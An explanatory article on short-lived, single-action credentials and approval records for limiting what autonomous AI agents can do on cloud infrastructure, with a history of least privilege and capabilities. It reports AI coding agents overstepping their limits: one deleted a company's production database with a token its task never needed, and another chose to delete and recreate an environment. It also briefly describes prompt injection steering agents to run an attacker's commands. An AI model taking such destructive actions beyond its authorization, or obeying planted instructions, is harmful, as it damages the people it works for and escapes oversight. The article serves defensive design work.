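# Short-lived credentials that authorize a single action by an autonomous system

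## Background: standing permissions and autonomous agents

A single-action credential permits one specific change, such as shutting down a particular server, and nothing else. A computer system issues it only after a person or program approves a recorded justification for the change. The credential expires within minutes, its recipient may not pass it on, and it can carry conditions that must hold when the action runs. Interest in the idea has grown because companies now let autonomous agents (programs, built on large language models, that choose and carry out their own steps) operate servers and databases. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) contains the fullest published design, called an Execution Identity. It is an alternative to the usual arrangement, in which an agent holds broad permissions all the time.

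### Credentials, accounts and roles

A credential is what a person or program presents to a computer system to show who they are or what they may do. It can be a password, a cryptographic key, or a long random string, which engineers usually call a token. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), an early tutorial on computer security, describes each protected object as if it were behind a wall with one door and a guard. The guard checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. The credential is what the visitor has. If it works for anyone who holds a copy, it is a bearer credential.

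Programs, like people, need credentials. A service account is an account that belongs to a program, such as a nightly database backup job. An administrator gives the account permissions, which usually stay until someone removes them. A standing role is a lasting set of permissions that the account can use whenever it acts. He and Yu give the example of an account named AgentServiceAccount with the permission TerminateInstance, where "instance" is the cloud industry's word for a rented server. Each time the account requests the termination of a server, the system checks whether the account has the permission and, if it does, terminates the server.

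### How a cloud provider decides

A cloud provider rents out servers, storage and databases, which customers control by sending requests over the network. He and Yu built their prototype on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which handles a request in three steps, described in its *Policy evaluation logic*. AWS first authenticates the sender by establishing which person or account the request comes from, though a few services accept anonymous requests and skip this step. It then gathers facts about the request to find the policies that apply. According to Sallai, in *IAM policy evaluation logic explained with examples*, these facts include who is asking, which action they want and on which resource, the sender's network address, and whether the sender logged in with a second factor. Policies are written rules that grant or refuse permissions, and administrators attach them to accounts or resources.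 Last, AWS compares the policies with the facts and allows or denies the request.

The comparison follows three rules from AWS's *How Amazon enforcement code logic evaluates requests to allow or deny access*. AWS denies every request by default, except those from the root user, the login with full access to everything in the customer's account. Any other request can succeed only if a policy explicitly allows it. An explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides an explicit permission in another.

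The first of these conservative rules follows an old recommendation. Saltzer and Schroeder advised that systems deny access by default and list the conditions for granting it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to block a legitimate request, and somebody complains, while a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed.

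AWS permission rules check facts about the caller and the command, but they don't normally consider a server's current traffic. Suppose a policy allows a service account to terminate any server the company owns. When the account asks to terminate one, AWS will find the permission, find no denial, and carry out the command, even if the server is handling every customer order at that moment. In He and Yu's prototype, a separate service has to check the traffic just before the command goes to AWS.

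### Least privilege, in breadth and in time

The standard advice on how much permission to grant also comes from Saltzer and Schroeder. Their principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses of a privilege less likely. If someone does suspect misuse, investigators have fewer programs to examine. The military rule of "need to know" is an example of the same principle.

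The principle of least privilege implies a limit on time, although its wording doesn't mention time and people mostly read it as advice to permit fewer actions and access to fewer files. Once a job has ended, no privileges are necessary to complete it. A program that keeps its permission to delete a database after the deletion is done therefore has more than it needs, just as a program with access to the wrong database does. Later statements of the principle make this explicit. In *Least Privilege*, an article for the US government's software security programme, Gegick and Barnum (2005) wrote that rights should be in effect "for the shortest duration necessary" and reminded readers to relinquish them. They also warned against permissions that go beyond what "an action" requires, which is a smaller unit than a job.

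Saltzer and Schroeder judged the dynamics of use, meaning how an owner establishes and later changes who may do what, to be at least as important as the static rules. Their example of the difficulty was an owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may wreck the work in progress. Short-lived permissions reduce this conflict by leaving less time in which anyone could need to revoke them, but they do not eliminate it.

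A standing role does badly on both counts. Take an agent that terminates three servers in a 30-day month and needs five minutes for each. It has a use for the permission for 15 minutes. A standing role supplies it for all 43,200 minutes of the month, and typically for every server in the group, not just those three. (In the simulated company that He and Yu used for their tests, a standing role could change 450 resources on average.)

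### Why agents make the problem worse

Administrators have long granted roles that were too broad, but with ordinary programs this often did no harm. A backup script may have permission to delete every database in a company, but it won't delete any of them if its author wrote no code to do so. The code limits the script much more tightly than the role does. An agent composes its commands as it runs, using its instructions, the material it reads and the output of a model, which can vary between runs. Because nobody can inspect the agent beforehand and list the commands it will send, the role is in practice the only firm limit on what it can do.

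According to He and Yu, existing access management assumes rational and trustworthy callers, and agents break that assumption. This is slightly unfair to older work, since Saltzer and Schroeder warned that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, and gave accidents and errors as their first reason for least privilege. Agents differ from people in degree, in that they send commands faster and their commands are harder to predict.

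The characteristic failure is a command that is well formed and permitted by the role but wrong in its context. He and Yu's *OpenKedge* (2026), an earlier paper on the system underneath their Execution Identity, gives examples. In one, an agent deletes an "unused" database on which a second, less visible workload depends. In another, a scheduling agent working from old data marks a service as offline while a human operator marks it as online, and the interface accepts both updates. The cause can also be malicious. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read, and the agent may then send the attacker's commands under its own account. In all of these cases the permission check works correctly, but it doesn't assess whether an action the account is allowed to take is a good idea at that moment.

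### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 shows how much access a single credential can give. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, kept its database with the hosting company Railway. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, founder Jeremy Crane said the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database while doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

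Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command, a short request to delete a storage volume by its identifier, which carries a bearer token. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports Crane's account that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway had given no warning that the token had "blanket authority" over Railway's whole interface, including the deletion of volumes. Crane said PocketOS would never have stored the token if he had known.

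Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Railway as explaining that deletions made through its web dashboard took effect after 48 hours, while those made through its programming interface were immediate and could not be undone. The company's data was recovered, and Railway has since applied the same delay to both routes.

The deletion supports limiting an agent's permissions to what its task requires, but it does not prove that agents need single-action credentials. The agent used a permission that its task never required. A credential for one approved domain change would certainly have stopped the deletion, but so would an ordinary standing token restricted to domains. Railway's 48-hour delay would have made the deletion harmless without any change to permissions.

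A dispute over an earlier case raises another doubt, about whether agents are the right thing to worry about. In February 2026 Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let its Kiro coding agent make certain changes and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the event affected one cost-reporting service in one region, and that the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have led to the same result with any developer tool or a manual command. Outsiders can't settle which account of Kiro's part is fairer. The answer matters less here because, if Amazon is right, broad roles are also a problem when people and ordinary tools use them. Amazon listed mandatory peer review for access to production systems among its remedies, so it too now requires someone's approval before granting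 the authority to act.

### One server at 14:00

The harder case is an agent that needs the dangerous permission for its work. For example, a company might use an agent to reduce its cloud bill by terminating unused servers. The agent proposes to terminate one server because its recent activity is close to zero. That server may be unused, but it may also be a standby that sits idle until another machine fails, or it may run a job once a month. Narrowing the agent's role doesn't help much, since the agent must be able to terminate servers and no administrator can say in advance which ones will be unused.

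A single-action credential for this proposal lets the agent terminate that one server between 14:00 and 14:05, provided the server carries no traffic when the agent sends the command. The worked example in He and Yu uses the same action, five-minute window and condition. If traffic appears at 14:02, the command fails, even though the credential has three minutes left. A command sent at 14:06 also fails. If a planted instruction leads the agent to target a different server, the credential does not authorize the termination.

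None of this protects the server if the decision to terminate it was a mistake. The traffic condition will catch a server that has become busy, but not the idle standby. Only a review of the proposal can do that, which is why the design ties the credential to a justification and an approval. Review is also not enough without the credential. If a company reviewed each proposal and then let the agent act under its standing role, the approval would not limit what the agent did next.

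He and Yu require that an action be justified before it is approved, and approved before any authority to act is granted. Execution counts as complete only when the record of it is safely stored.

1. **Proposal.** The agent states the change it wants, the termination of this server. It has no power to make the change itself.
2. **Justification.** A trusted service, not the agent, draws up a structured record of the proposal, which He and Yu call a Justification Proof. It covers the server's current state, the company's rules on destructive actions, the risk, and the widest authority that anyone may issue for this change. That last part is the boundary.
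3. **Approval.** Several evaluators, which may be programs or people, examine the same record, and each one approves, rejects or abstains. A rule fixed beforehand turns their answers into a decision.
4. **Credential.** If the decision is to approve, a trusted service known as the broker issues a credential that is no wider than the boundary. It may be narrower.
5. **Execution.** The broker checks the traffic once more and compares the actual command with the credential. Then the command goes to the target service, here the cloud provider's interface, which terminates the server.
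6. **Record.** An append-only record links the proposal, the justification, every evaluator's answer, the credential, the command and the result. Proposals that the evaluators turned down go into it too.

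## Capabilities, roles and temporary roles compared

The credential for the 14:00 termination names one server and one operation. Operating-system researchers proposed permissions of this kind sixty years ago and called them capabilities. He and Yu describe their Execution Identity as "a per-decision capability", which is only partly right. The credential is as narrow as a capability, but the holder of a capability can normally pass it on and needs no recorded approval to use it.

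### One table, read by column and by row

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1966) proposes a way to stop programs that share a computer from interfering with each other. Each computation, a group of processes working on the same job, has its own list of capabilities. A capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and indicates what the computation may do with it, such as read it but not write it. To use a capability, the program gives its position in the list, and the system looks up the entry. Because the program supplies only a position, it can't forge a capability or refer to a segment that isn't on its list.

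Most systems use access control lists instead of capabilities. Each list belongs to an object and records which accounts may use it, and how. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses a small table of users and files to show how these lists relate to capabilities.

| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
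| Carol | read | write | read |

The middle column shows that Alice and Carol may write to /u/markm/foo. That column is the file's access control list, which the system stores with the file. Alice's row shows that she may read /etc/passwd and write to /u/markm/foo. That row is her list of capabilities, which the system stores with her.

Access control lists and capabilities can record the same table of permissions at a given moment, but they differ in how programs use the entries and how the entries change. Miller and colleagues call the belief that the two are equivalent the Equivalence Myth. An access control list has to refer to its users by name, so somebody must keep the names up to date. That is manageable for employees but unworkable for programs that start and stop all day. In practice, the lists therefore name accounts, and every program Alice starts gets all of her permissions.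 In a capability system, each running program can have its own list, so Alice can start a text editor that may write to /u/markm/foo and access nothing else.

Access control lists and capabilities also differ in how a program requests a file. Under an access control list, the program gives the file's name, which carries no permission, and the system decides whether to allow the request. Under capabilities, the program's reference to the file is also its permission to use it.

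### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, explains why this second difference matters with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler was in a directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted it to collect statistics about how people used the programming language and write them to STAT, a file in that directory, so they gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

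SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing information. A user who had learned the name gave BILL as the file for the debugging output. The compiler requested the file from the operating system, which opened it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The compiler then wrote its debugging output over the billing information.

The compiler had two sets of permissions, the user's, meant for the debugging output, and its own, meant for the statistics. It could not tell the operating system which set to use. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy because it acts on behalf of others and mixes up their authority with its own.

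Hardy goes through the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in the SYSX directory, but some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to the file BILL by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The engineers did add a command that let the compiler choose between its two sources of permission, but some applications soon needed more than two, and the system also had kinds of permission unrelated to files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

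In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it only to write statistics. For the debugging output, the user gives the compiler a capability for the destination file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for BILL therefore cannot have the compiler write debugging output there, even if they know the file's name.

Capabilities let a programmer write a deputy that can't be confused, but only if all access goes through capabilities and the deputy uses each one for its proper purpose. A compiler that can still open files by name can still be fooled. Hardy reports that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries all its capabilities until one works risks being confused again.

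That last assumption is weak for an agent, which chooses among its permissions by interpreting text. Suppose an agent holds capabilities to terminate two servers, and a planted instruction leads it to pick the wrong one. Both capabilities are genuine, so the termination goes ahead. A single-action credential avoids this by allowing the agent to terminate only one server.

It also creates a new deputy, the broker, which acts for many agents and can obtain authority over every server they manage. If the broker took a server's name from an agent's command and terminated that server under its own full permissions, it would repeat the compiler's mistake. He and Yu's broker compares each command with the credential and acts through a temporary AWS session that it has restricted to the approved boundary. The design needs this check because the broker receives the server's name and the permission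 separately.

### Ambient authority

Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens or stays shut depending on who approaches. On Unix, for example, a program opens a file by naming it, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program.

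A standing role is ambient too, because the agent never specifies which of the account's permissions it is using, and AWS looks for one that fits. These policies aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense, even though administrators attach them to the account like a row of the table, because the name of the server still comes from somewhere other than the policy.

The token in the PocketOS deletion did not strictly carry ambient authority, because the agent selected it by including it in the request. But the request named the storage volume separately, and the token covered every volume. Making a program choose its credential therefore provides little protection if the credential grants access to everything.

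### Narrowing a permission

A program that holds a permission often needs to give another party a narrower one, which security researchers call attenuation. Dennis and Van Horn's design already had an operation for this. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's history of capability computers, lists it as GRANT. The operation copies a capability to a subordinate program's capability list with whatever access rights the superior program specifies.

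GRANT depends on a trusted system that keeps the lists. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to do the same with credentials that travel over a network, where no such system oversees both parties. A macaroon is a bearer credential that carries a list of restrictions, called caveats. Any holder can add a caveat without contacting the service that issued the macaroon, and nobody can remove one that an earlier holder added.

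It works by means of a keyed hash, HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and produces a short string. Nobody can compute the string without the key, or work back from the string to the key. In one of their examples, a storage service holds numbered chunks of data and a secret key $K$. It picks a random number $n$ and issues a macaroon consisting of $n$ and the string $s_0$, which gives full access to every chunk. Two holders then narrow it in turn:

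$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n), \qquad s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1), \qquad s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$$

The first holder writes the caveat $c_1$, which limits access to chunks 100 to 500. It computes $s_1$ using $s_0$ as the key, then passes on $n$, $c_1$ and $s_1$ while keeping $s_0$ to itself. The next holder adds $c_2$, which permits only reading, and passes on $n$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $s_2$.

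When a request arrives with this last macaroon, the service recomputes the chain from $K$. If the result matches $s_2$, nobody has altered the caveats, and the service then checks that the request satisfies them all. To write data, a recipient would have to present a macaroon without $c_2$, which requires $s_1$, and $s_2$ doesn't reveal $s_1$. Adding a more permissive caveat wouldn't help, because every caveat must hold. The scheme is simple, but only the service that knows $K$ can verify the macaroon.

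Caveats can also limit when and from which network address a request may come, or require fresh proof from a third party. Birgisson and colleagues mention a macaroon that works only if an abuse-detection service has approved the request and it comes from a particular device with a particular user logged in. Most of the 14:00 credential would fit this format, with caveats for the operation, the server, the five-minute window and proof of zero traffic from a monitoring service. Narrow, conditional, short-lived credentials therefore predate He and Yu's design. However, the chain of hashes doesn't count uses, and the original macaroon in the example gave full access before anyone had reviewed a particular request. He and Yu's design rules out such access.

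*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) adapts macaroons to AI agents. It reports that adding a caveat locally is 30 times faster than OAuth token exchange, the standard method, in which an agent asks a central server for a narrower token. That speed is useful when agents divide a large task among themselves, but it matters much less for a single-action credential, which has hardly anything left to narrow.

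### A role for an hour

Just-in-time access is the usual way to replace a standing role with a temporary one. For example, an engineer has no permission to terminate servers until she requests a role that includes it and a colleague or an automatic rule approves. The system withdraws the role after a fixed period, such as an hour. The same arrangement can work for an agent.

The agent from the background section terminates three servers in a 30-day month. Multiplying resources by minutes gives a rough measure of its exposure. If its role covers 450 resources, the average in He and Yu's simulated company, a standing role exposes them for 43,200 minutes, or 19.4 million resource-minutes. Three one-hour temporary roles covering the same resources total 81,000 resource-minutes, and three single-action credentials, each for one server and five minutes, total 15.

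The measure is crude because it treats all resources as equally valuable and all minutes as equally dangerous. It probably makes the one-hour role look safer than it is. An hour limits a person who has to find each server and type each command, but the PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds. An agent that goes wrong at the start of its hour could do most of the damage that a standing role allows. For a fast program, cutting the number of resources it can reach limits the damage more than cutting the minutes.

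He and Yu did not test this alternative. They compared their design with a standing role and with a policy check followed by execution under the same standing authority. Their figure of 450 resources against one therefore measures the gain over a broad role. A company that already narrows its roles carefully would gain less.

An administrator could create a just-in-time role that permits only the termination of a single server and expires at 14:05. This role would differ from a single-action credential only in what the reviewer approves. The reviewer of an ordinary just-in-time role decides whether an engineer or agent should hold the role for a while, whereas the evaluators in He and Yu's design decide whether the agent should terminate this server.

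### The four compared

The table sets out the usual form of each arrangement. Real systems blur the differences, as the one-server role shows.

| | Standing role | Role for an hour | Classic capability | Single-action credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breadth** | Everything in the role | Everything in the role | One object, stated operations | One action on the approved resources |
| **Duration** | Until someone removes it | One hour | Usually as long as the holder keeps it | Minutes |
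| **Uses** | Unlimited | Unlimited within the hour | Usually unlimited | One |
| **Transfer** | Belongs to an account, though others may copy the account's keys | Same as a standing role | Holder may pass it on | Forbidden |
| **Source of authority** | An administrator's past decision about the account | Approval of a request for the role | Creation of the object, or a gift from another holder | Approval of a recorded justification |

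Miller and colleagues concede that once a program holds a capability, nobody else can take it away. But the giver can arrange in advance to cut off the access it provides. If Alice wants to lend Bob access to a file, she gives him a capability to a small forwarding program that passes his requests on to the file, and she keeps the means to switch the forwarding off. Once she switches it off, Bob and anyone he passed the capability to still hold it, but it no longer gives them access to the file.

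Capabilities are harder to transfer than the table suggests. In what Miller and colleagues call object-capability systems, which include most capability systems built so far, Alice can give Bob a capability only if she already holds one that lets her send him messages. Anyone who wants to prevent the transfer can make sure she doesn't hold one. Many of these systems also store capabilities apart from ordinary data, so a program can't leak one by copying it into a file. A credential sent over the internet, however, is ordinary data, so anyone who intercepts it has a copy. That copy works as well as the original unless the service checks more than possession. A single-action credential therefore needs both an explicit ban on transfer and a mechanism to enforce it. He and Yu call the Execution Identity non-transferable but do not specify such a mechanism.

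Operating systems provide a precedent for limiting the number of uses. A program that receives a request from another program needs permission to reply, but only once. The documentation for L4Re, an operating-system framework, describes a "use-once, explicit reply capability" whose slot is released as soon as the program has replied. In seL4, a small operating-system core built on capabilities, a contributor to the mailing list explained in 2016 that a call is roughly equivalent to creating a channel for the reply, sending the request with a capability that permits only sending on that channel, waiting for the answer, and destroying the channel. The system does all this as one indivisible operation.

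According to the same explanation, the reply may come from the program that received the request "or whoever they handed the reply cap to", so a permission can work only once and still be transferable. A designer who wants a permission to be both single-use and non-transferable has to enforce each limit separately. Single use is easier to enforce in the operating system, because the same core creates the reply capability and handles its use. A cloud provider that receives a command from a broker doesn't automatically have a record of whether the approval behind it has already been used.

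### Whether "capability" is still the right word

People who work on AI agents use the word "capability" loosely. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the authority its broker issues as a "short-lived, revocable, auditable runtime capability". *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes tokens that name the agent they are for. A service may also require the agent to prove its identity with a cryptographic key, which makes a stolen token useless without the key, but the paper still calls it a capability token. The same paper also refers to "high capability language models", using the word in its everyday sense of what a model is able to do.

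Miller and colleagues would not call a single-action credential a capability. They argue that a true capability is a reference to an object, and that something which behaves like a key or a ticket is not one. The credential names its server, but the agent's command also names a server, and the broker has to compare the two. The closest match among the systems they examine is SPKI, in which a signed certificate states a resource and the kind of access, while the resource's name can still circulate without the certificate. The match covers only how the credential refers to its object, because SPKI does not restrict passing certificates along.

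A good argument on the other side is that the credential combines the operation and the object in one item that the agent can't forge, and replaces a search through everything the account is allowed to do. Those features would have saved Tymshare's billing file. A 2017 essay on the software blog Habitat Chronicles advises readers not to let the word "capabilities" mislead them and to concentrate on the underlying ideas, which seems sensible here.

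"Credential" is still a safer name than "capability". An engineer who knows capabilities would expect holding one to be enough to use it, and would expect to be able to give a helper program a narrower copy. Neither is true of a single-action credential, and an engineer who builds on the first assumption will produce a bearer token that works for anyone who steals it.

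## The recorded justification as the source of permission

A single-action credential can be no more sensible than the recorded justification behind it. The name He and Yu gave their record, Justification Proof, is too strong, because the record is not a mathematical proof and they describe it as only "a claim" until the evaluators approve it.

### The five fields

He and Yu write a Justification Proof as $(M, S, \Pi, R, B)$. The table shows the five fields for the termination at 14:00. The kinds of information follow He and Yu's example of a server termination, but the server's name and other details are fictional.

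| Field | Contents | Entry for the 14:00 termination |
|---|---|---|
| **Change** ($M$) | The proposed action and its target | Terminate the server batch-07 |
| **Context snapshot** ($S$) | The facts behind the decision | At 13:52: no traffic, no system on record as depending on the server, data team as owner, no protection tag, no open incident |
| **Policy basis** ($\Pi$) | The policies that apply, with their versions and constraints | Destructive-action policy, version 12, which allows the termination of unprotected servers without traffic |
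| **Risk assessment** ($R$) | The risk class and the strength of approval it calls for | High risk, because nobody can undo a termination, so the stricter approval rule applies |
| **Boundary** ($B$) | The widest authority anyone may issue | Terminate batch-07, between 14:00 and 14:05, if it has no traffic at that moment |

The boundary limits the action, the resources, the time and the obligations. It can also be empty. If batch-07 had a protection tag and the policy forbade terminating protected servers, the record would permit no credential.

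The record has no field for the agent's reasons. It may link to a plan that the agent wrote or to simulation results, but anything that bears on the authorization has to appear in a form that a program can examine. The record also has no field for the agent's name, although the context snapshot could include it.

### How a trusted service builds the record

The service starts with the agent's request $I$, the available facts $C$ and the company's policies $P$, and works through four steps:

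$$
\begin{aligned}
I' &= \mathrm{Normalize}(I)\\
S &= \mathrm{BindContext}(I', C)\\
(\Pi, R) &= \mathrm{EvaluatePolicy}(S, P)\\
B &= \mathrm{DeriveBoundary}(\Pi, R)
\end{aligned}
$$

1. **Normalize.** The agent may have used a nickname for the server or the format of some particular tool. The service translates the request into a standard form, "TerminateInstance, batch-07", which becomes the change field.
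2. **Bind context.** The service looks up the server's traffic, owner, tags, dependencies and any current incident. He and Yu's prototype typically did this in under 20 milliseconds, with a median of nine lookups running in parallel.
3. **Evaluate policy.** It loads the current version of the policies, finds those that apply and assigns a risk class.
4. **Derive boundary.** From the policies and the risk, it works out the most that any credential for this change could permit.

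The formulas are a sketch. The last step takes only the policies and the risk as inputs, yet its output has to name batch-07, so the intermediate results must carry the target. The order of the steps matters more than the notation because the service fixes the boundary before anyone approves anything, which lets each evaluator see the most that an approval could lead to. The finished record had a median size of 6.4 kilobytes in the prototype, or roughly a thousand words of text.

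He and Yu require a valid record to have three properties.

Every assumption that matters to the authorization must be in the record or in a linked document that nobody can alter. An engineer's memory that batch-07 is a standby for another machine doesn't count until someone writes it down where the service will find it.

An evaluator or auditor can judge the proposal again from the stored record, without the agent's prompts or any account of how the agent reached its proposal.

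The recorded justification alone must determine the credential's outer limits. The broker may shorten a five-minute limit to two minutes, for example, but it may not extend it.

### Explanations, tickets and logs

He and Yu's earlier design, in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), did rely on the agent's explanation. The agent submits an action, a target and a plain-language justification, such as "Memory exhaustion" for terminating a node. The system then compares the stated reason with its own measurements. If the agent wants to terminate a machine because of high processor use but monitoring data show a load of 15%, the system refuses. In a simulated test with 2,500 unsafe requests, written rules stopped 2,325 and this comparison stopped the other 175.

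The comparison catches false reasons, but it can't catch a bad reason that is true. For example, "Recent activity is close to zero" is true of an idle standby. In the Justification Proof, the trusted service therefore collects the facts itself, including facts that the agent didn't mention. The evaluators can then look at the state of the server instead of asking whether the agent's account is consistent.

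A ticket number is an even weaker justification. It refers to a decision stored somewhere else, often in free text that people can edit later, and it sets no limit that a program could enforce. A conventional audit log is precise, but it records an action only after it happens, such as an account terminating batch-07 at 14:02. A Justification Proof sets out the grounds for the action beforehand.

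### Justification tokens in software deployment

*Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) proposed a simpler kind of recorded justification thirteen months before the Execution Identity. It covers automated software deployment, in which programs called jobs build a new version of an application and install it on a company's servers. Each job has an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. But two jobs may share an identity while only one has approval to deploy to production, so identity alone doesn't determine what a job may do.

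A justification token is a signed message from whatever system the company uses for approvals. Avirneni's sample contains a change number, the status "approved", the release manager's address, issue and expiry times, the name of the source system, and a reason, "Emergency patch to fix SLA breach" (an SLA is a promised level of service). A broker gives the token and the job's identity to a program that checks the request against written rules. If the rules allow it, the broker can obtain AWS credentials that last 15 minutes. When someone withdraws the approval, the broker stops issuing new credentials, but those already issued keep working until they expire.

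This is much less than a Justification Proof. The sample token lasts almost six hours and names neither an action nor a target. In Avirneni's example, the rule has to supply both by allowing one job to deploy to one group of servers if it presents that change number. Neither the token nor the rule identifies the software version, so the job could deploy something other than what the release manager intended. The token also omits the facts the release manager considered, so an auditor can find out who approved the deployment and roughly why, but cannot reassess the decision.

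One advantage of the token is that a company could adopt it quickly, since it can come from approval and incident tools that many companies already run. Avirneni also still requires the job's identity for access and adds the justification as a further condition, whereas He and Yu give identity a lesser role.

### Proof-carrying authorization

Computer scientists had already attached formal proofs to requests in the 1990s. *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) describes a scheme in which whoever wants access constructs a proof that the server's policy permits it, and the server checks the proof. In the paper's example, Alice wants to read a file called foo on Bob's server, and Charlie, a certification authority, vouches for which cryptographic key belongs to whom.

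Bob starts with three assumptions: Charlie is a trustworthy authority on keys, a certain key is Charlie's, and Alice controls the statement "read foo". "Controls" has an exact definition, which says that if $A$ makes the statement $F$, then $F$ counts as true:

$$A \text{ controls } F \;\equiv\; (A \text{ says } F) \rightarrow F$$

Alice sends two signed messages with her request. One is a certificate, signed with Charlie's key, stating that the key $K_a$ is hers. The other is "read foo", signed with $K_a$. Her proof then runs as follows.

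1. Charlie's key signed the certificate, so Charlie says that $K_a$ is Alice's key.
2. Bob trusts Charlie about keys, so $K_a$ is Alice's key.
3. $K_a$ signed "read foo", so Alice says "read foo".
4. Alice controls "read foo", so "read foo" holds, and Bob lets her read the file.

Alice has to construct the proof because Appel and Felten chose a logic so expressive that no general procedure can find a proof of every true statement in it. Checking a finished proof is still simple. But Alice can't construct one unless Bob tells her the relevant parts of his policy. *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (2023) adds that, with this approach, the checker needs access to all the policies and proofs can grow arbitrarily large, though it also describes some ways to shrink them.

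The requester in such a scheme can be completely untrustworthy, because a faulty proof fails the check. A Justification Proof doesn't offer this protection. An evaluator can confirm that the boundary agrees with the policy, but "nothing depends on batch-07" doesn't logically follow from "no system on record as depending on batch-07". Drawing that conclusion takes judgement and trustworthy data, which is why He and Yu don't let the agent write the record.

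The two approaches also differ in what they establish. Alice's proof shows that Bob's policy lets her read the file, but not whether reading it this afternoon is wise. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) makes a similar distinction between authorization logics, which typically deal with who may read or write a resource, and the newer systems for agents, which assess a proposed operation with its parameters and context.

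The recent designs differ less from the older ones than they appear to. Bob could adopt the assumption "terminating batch-07 is allowed if these four evaluators say so and the monitoring service says there is no traffic". The signatures of the evaluators and the monitoring service would then replace Charlie's certificate, and the rest of the older system would work as before. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a related design for high-risk AI actions, says that established logics could implement its derivation of decisions, and it does not claim a new kind of proof. The recent designs mainly add requirements for what a decision must take into account.

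### The argument for replacing roles

He and Yu don't set out their case against roles as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

1. An agent's identity does not show that a particular act is safe.
2. People and programs can inspect a recorded decision about that act.
3. Therefore the authority to act should come from the decision, and not from the agent's role.

They conclude that the agent's identity is "metadata for the decision, not the source of authority".

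Establishing who an agent is does not imply that a given request is authorized, and neither does a user's delegation of some power to it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) expresses this point in symbols. But identity can still be evidence about whether a request is safe, without settling the matter. If one agent has proposed fifty terminations without a mistake and another has twice tried to terminate a live database, an evaluator would want to know which agent made a new request.

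A standing role can also be inspected if it comes from a recorded decision. An administrator granted it, probably after somebody filed a request, and anyone with access can read both the request and the grant. The difference is that the administrator decided about a whole class of acts months ago, while the evaluators decide about batch-07 today and can see today's traffic.

Explicitness requires every relevant assumption to be in the record, but someone who inspects only the record can't tell what is missing from it. Suppose nobody recorded in the dependency database that batch-07 is a standby. The context snapshot will then show no dependants, the evaluators may well approve the proposal, and an auditor who repeats the evaluation a month later will reach the same wrong answer from the same record. He and Yu also exclude "informal operator memory" from the record, but a person who approves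 a proposal may rely on it, and the design makes written comments from evaluators optional.

The step to the conclusion is the weakest part. If identity isn't enough, a system needs something in addition to it, and Avirneni's tokens provide that while leaving identity in place. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also keep identity. They tie together the agent, the request, the context and the policy with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. They point out that if they dropped the agent, one agent could use another's proof. Their prototype leaves out the context, which batch-07 would depend on most. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) likewise defines authority by six elements, including an actor and a traceable chain of justification.

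A better argument for taking the role away doesn't depend on inspection. An agent with a broad role can bypass the review, but an attacker who hijacks an agent without one can only make proposals. This is a reason to remove the agent's power to act directly, but not to ignore who the agent is.

### Stale facts and wrong policies

The context snapshot for batch-07 dates from 13:52. Suppose that at 13:58 another machine starts to fail, and engineers make batch-07 its standby. At 14:01 the broker checks batch-07's traffic, finds none, and allows the termination. Every step works as designed, but the broker repeats only the checks that the boundary lists as obligations, and a check for new standby relationships isn't one of them.

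*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's general authority from the authorization of one particular request, and observes that the authorization can go stale while the authority stays the same. In this case, nobody changed the policy or the agent's standing between 13:52 and 14:01. A company could add "no new dependants" to the obligations, and probably should for a termination. But it can't repeat every lookup just before every command, and even if it did, a short gap would remain between the last lookup and the command.

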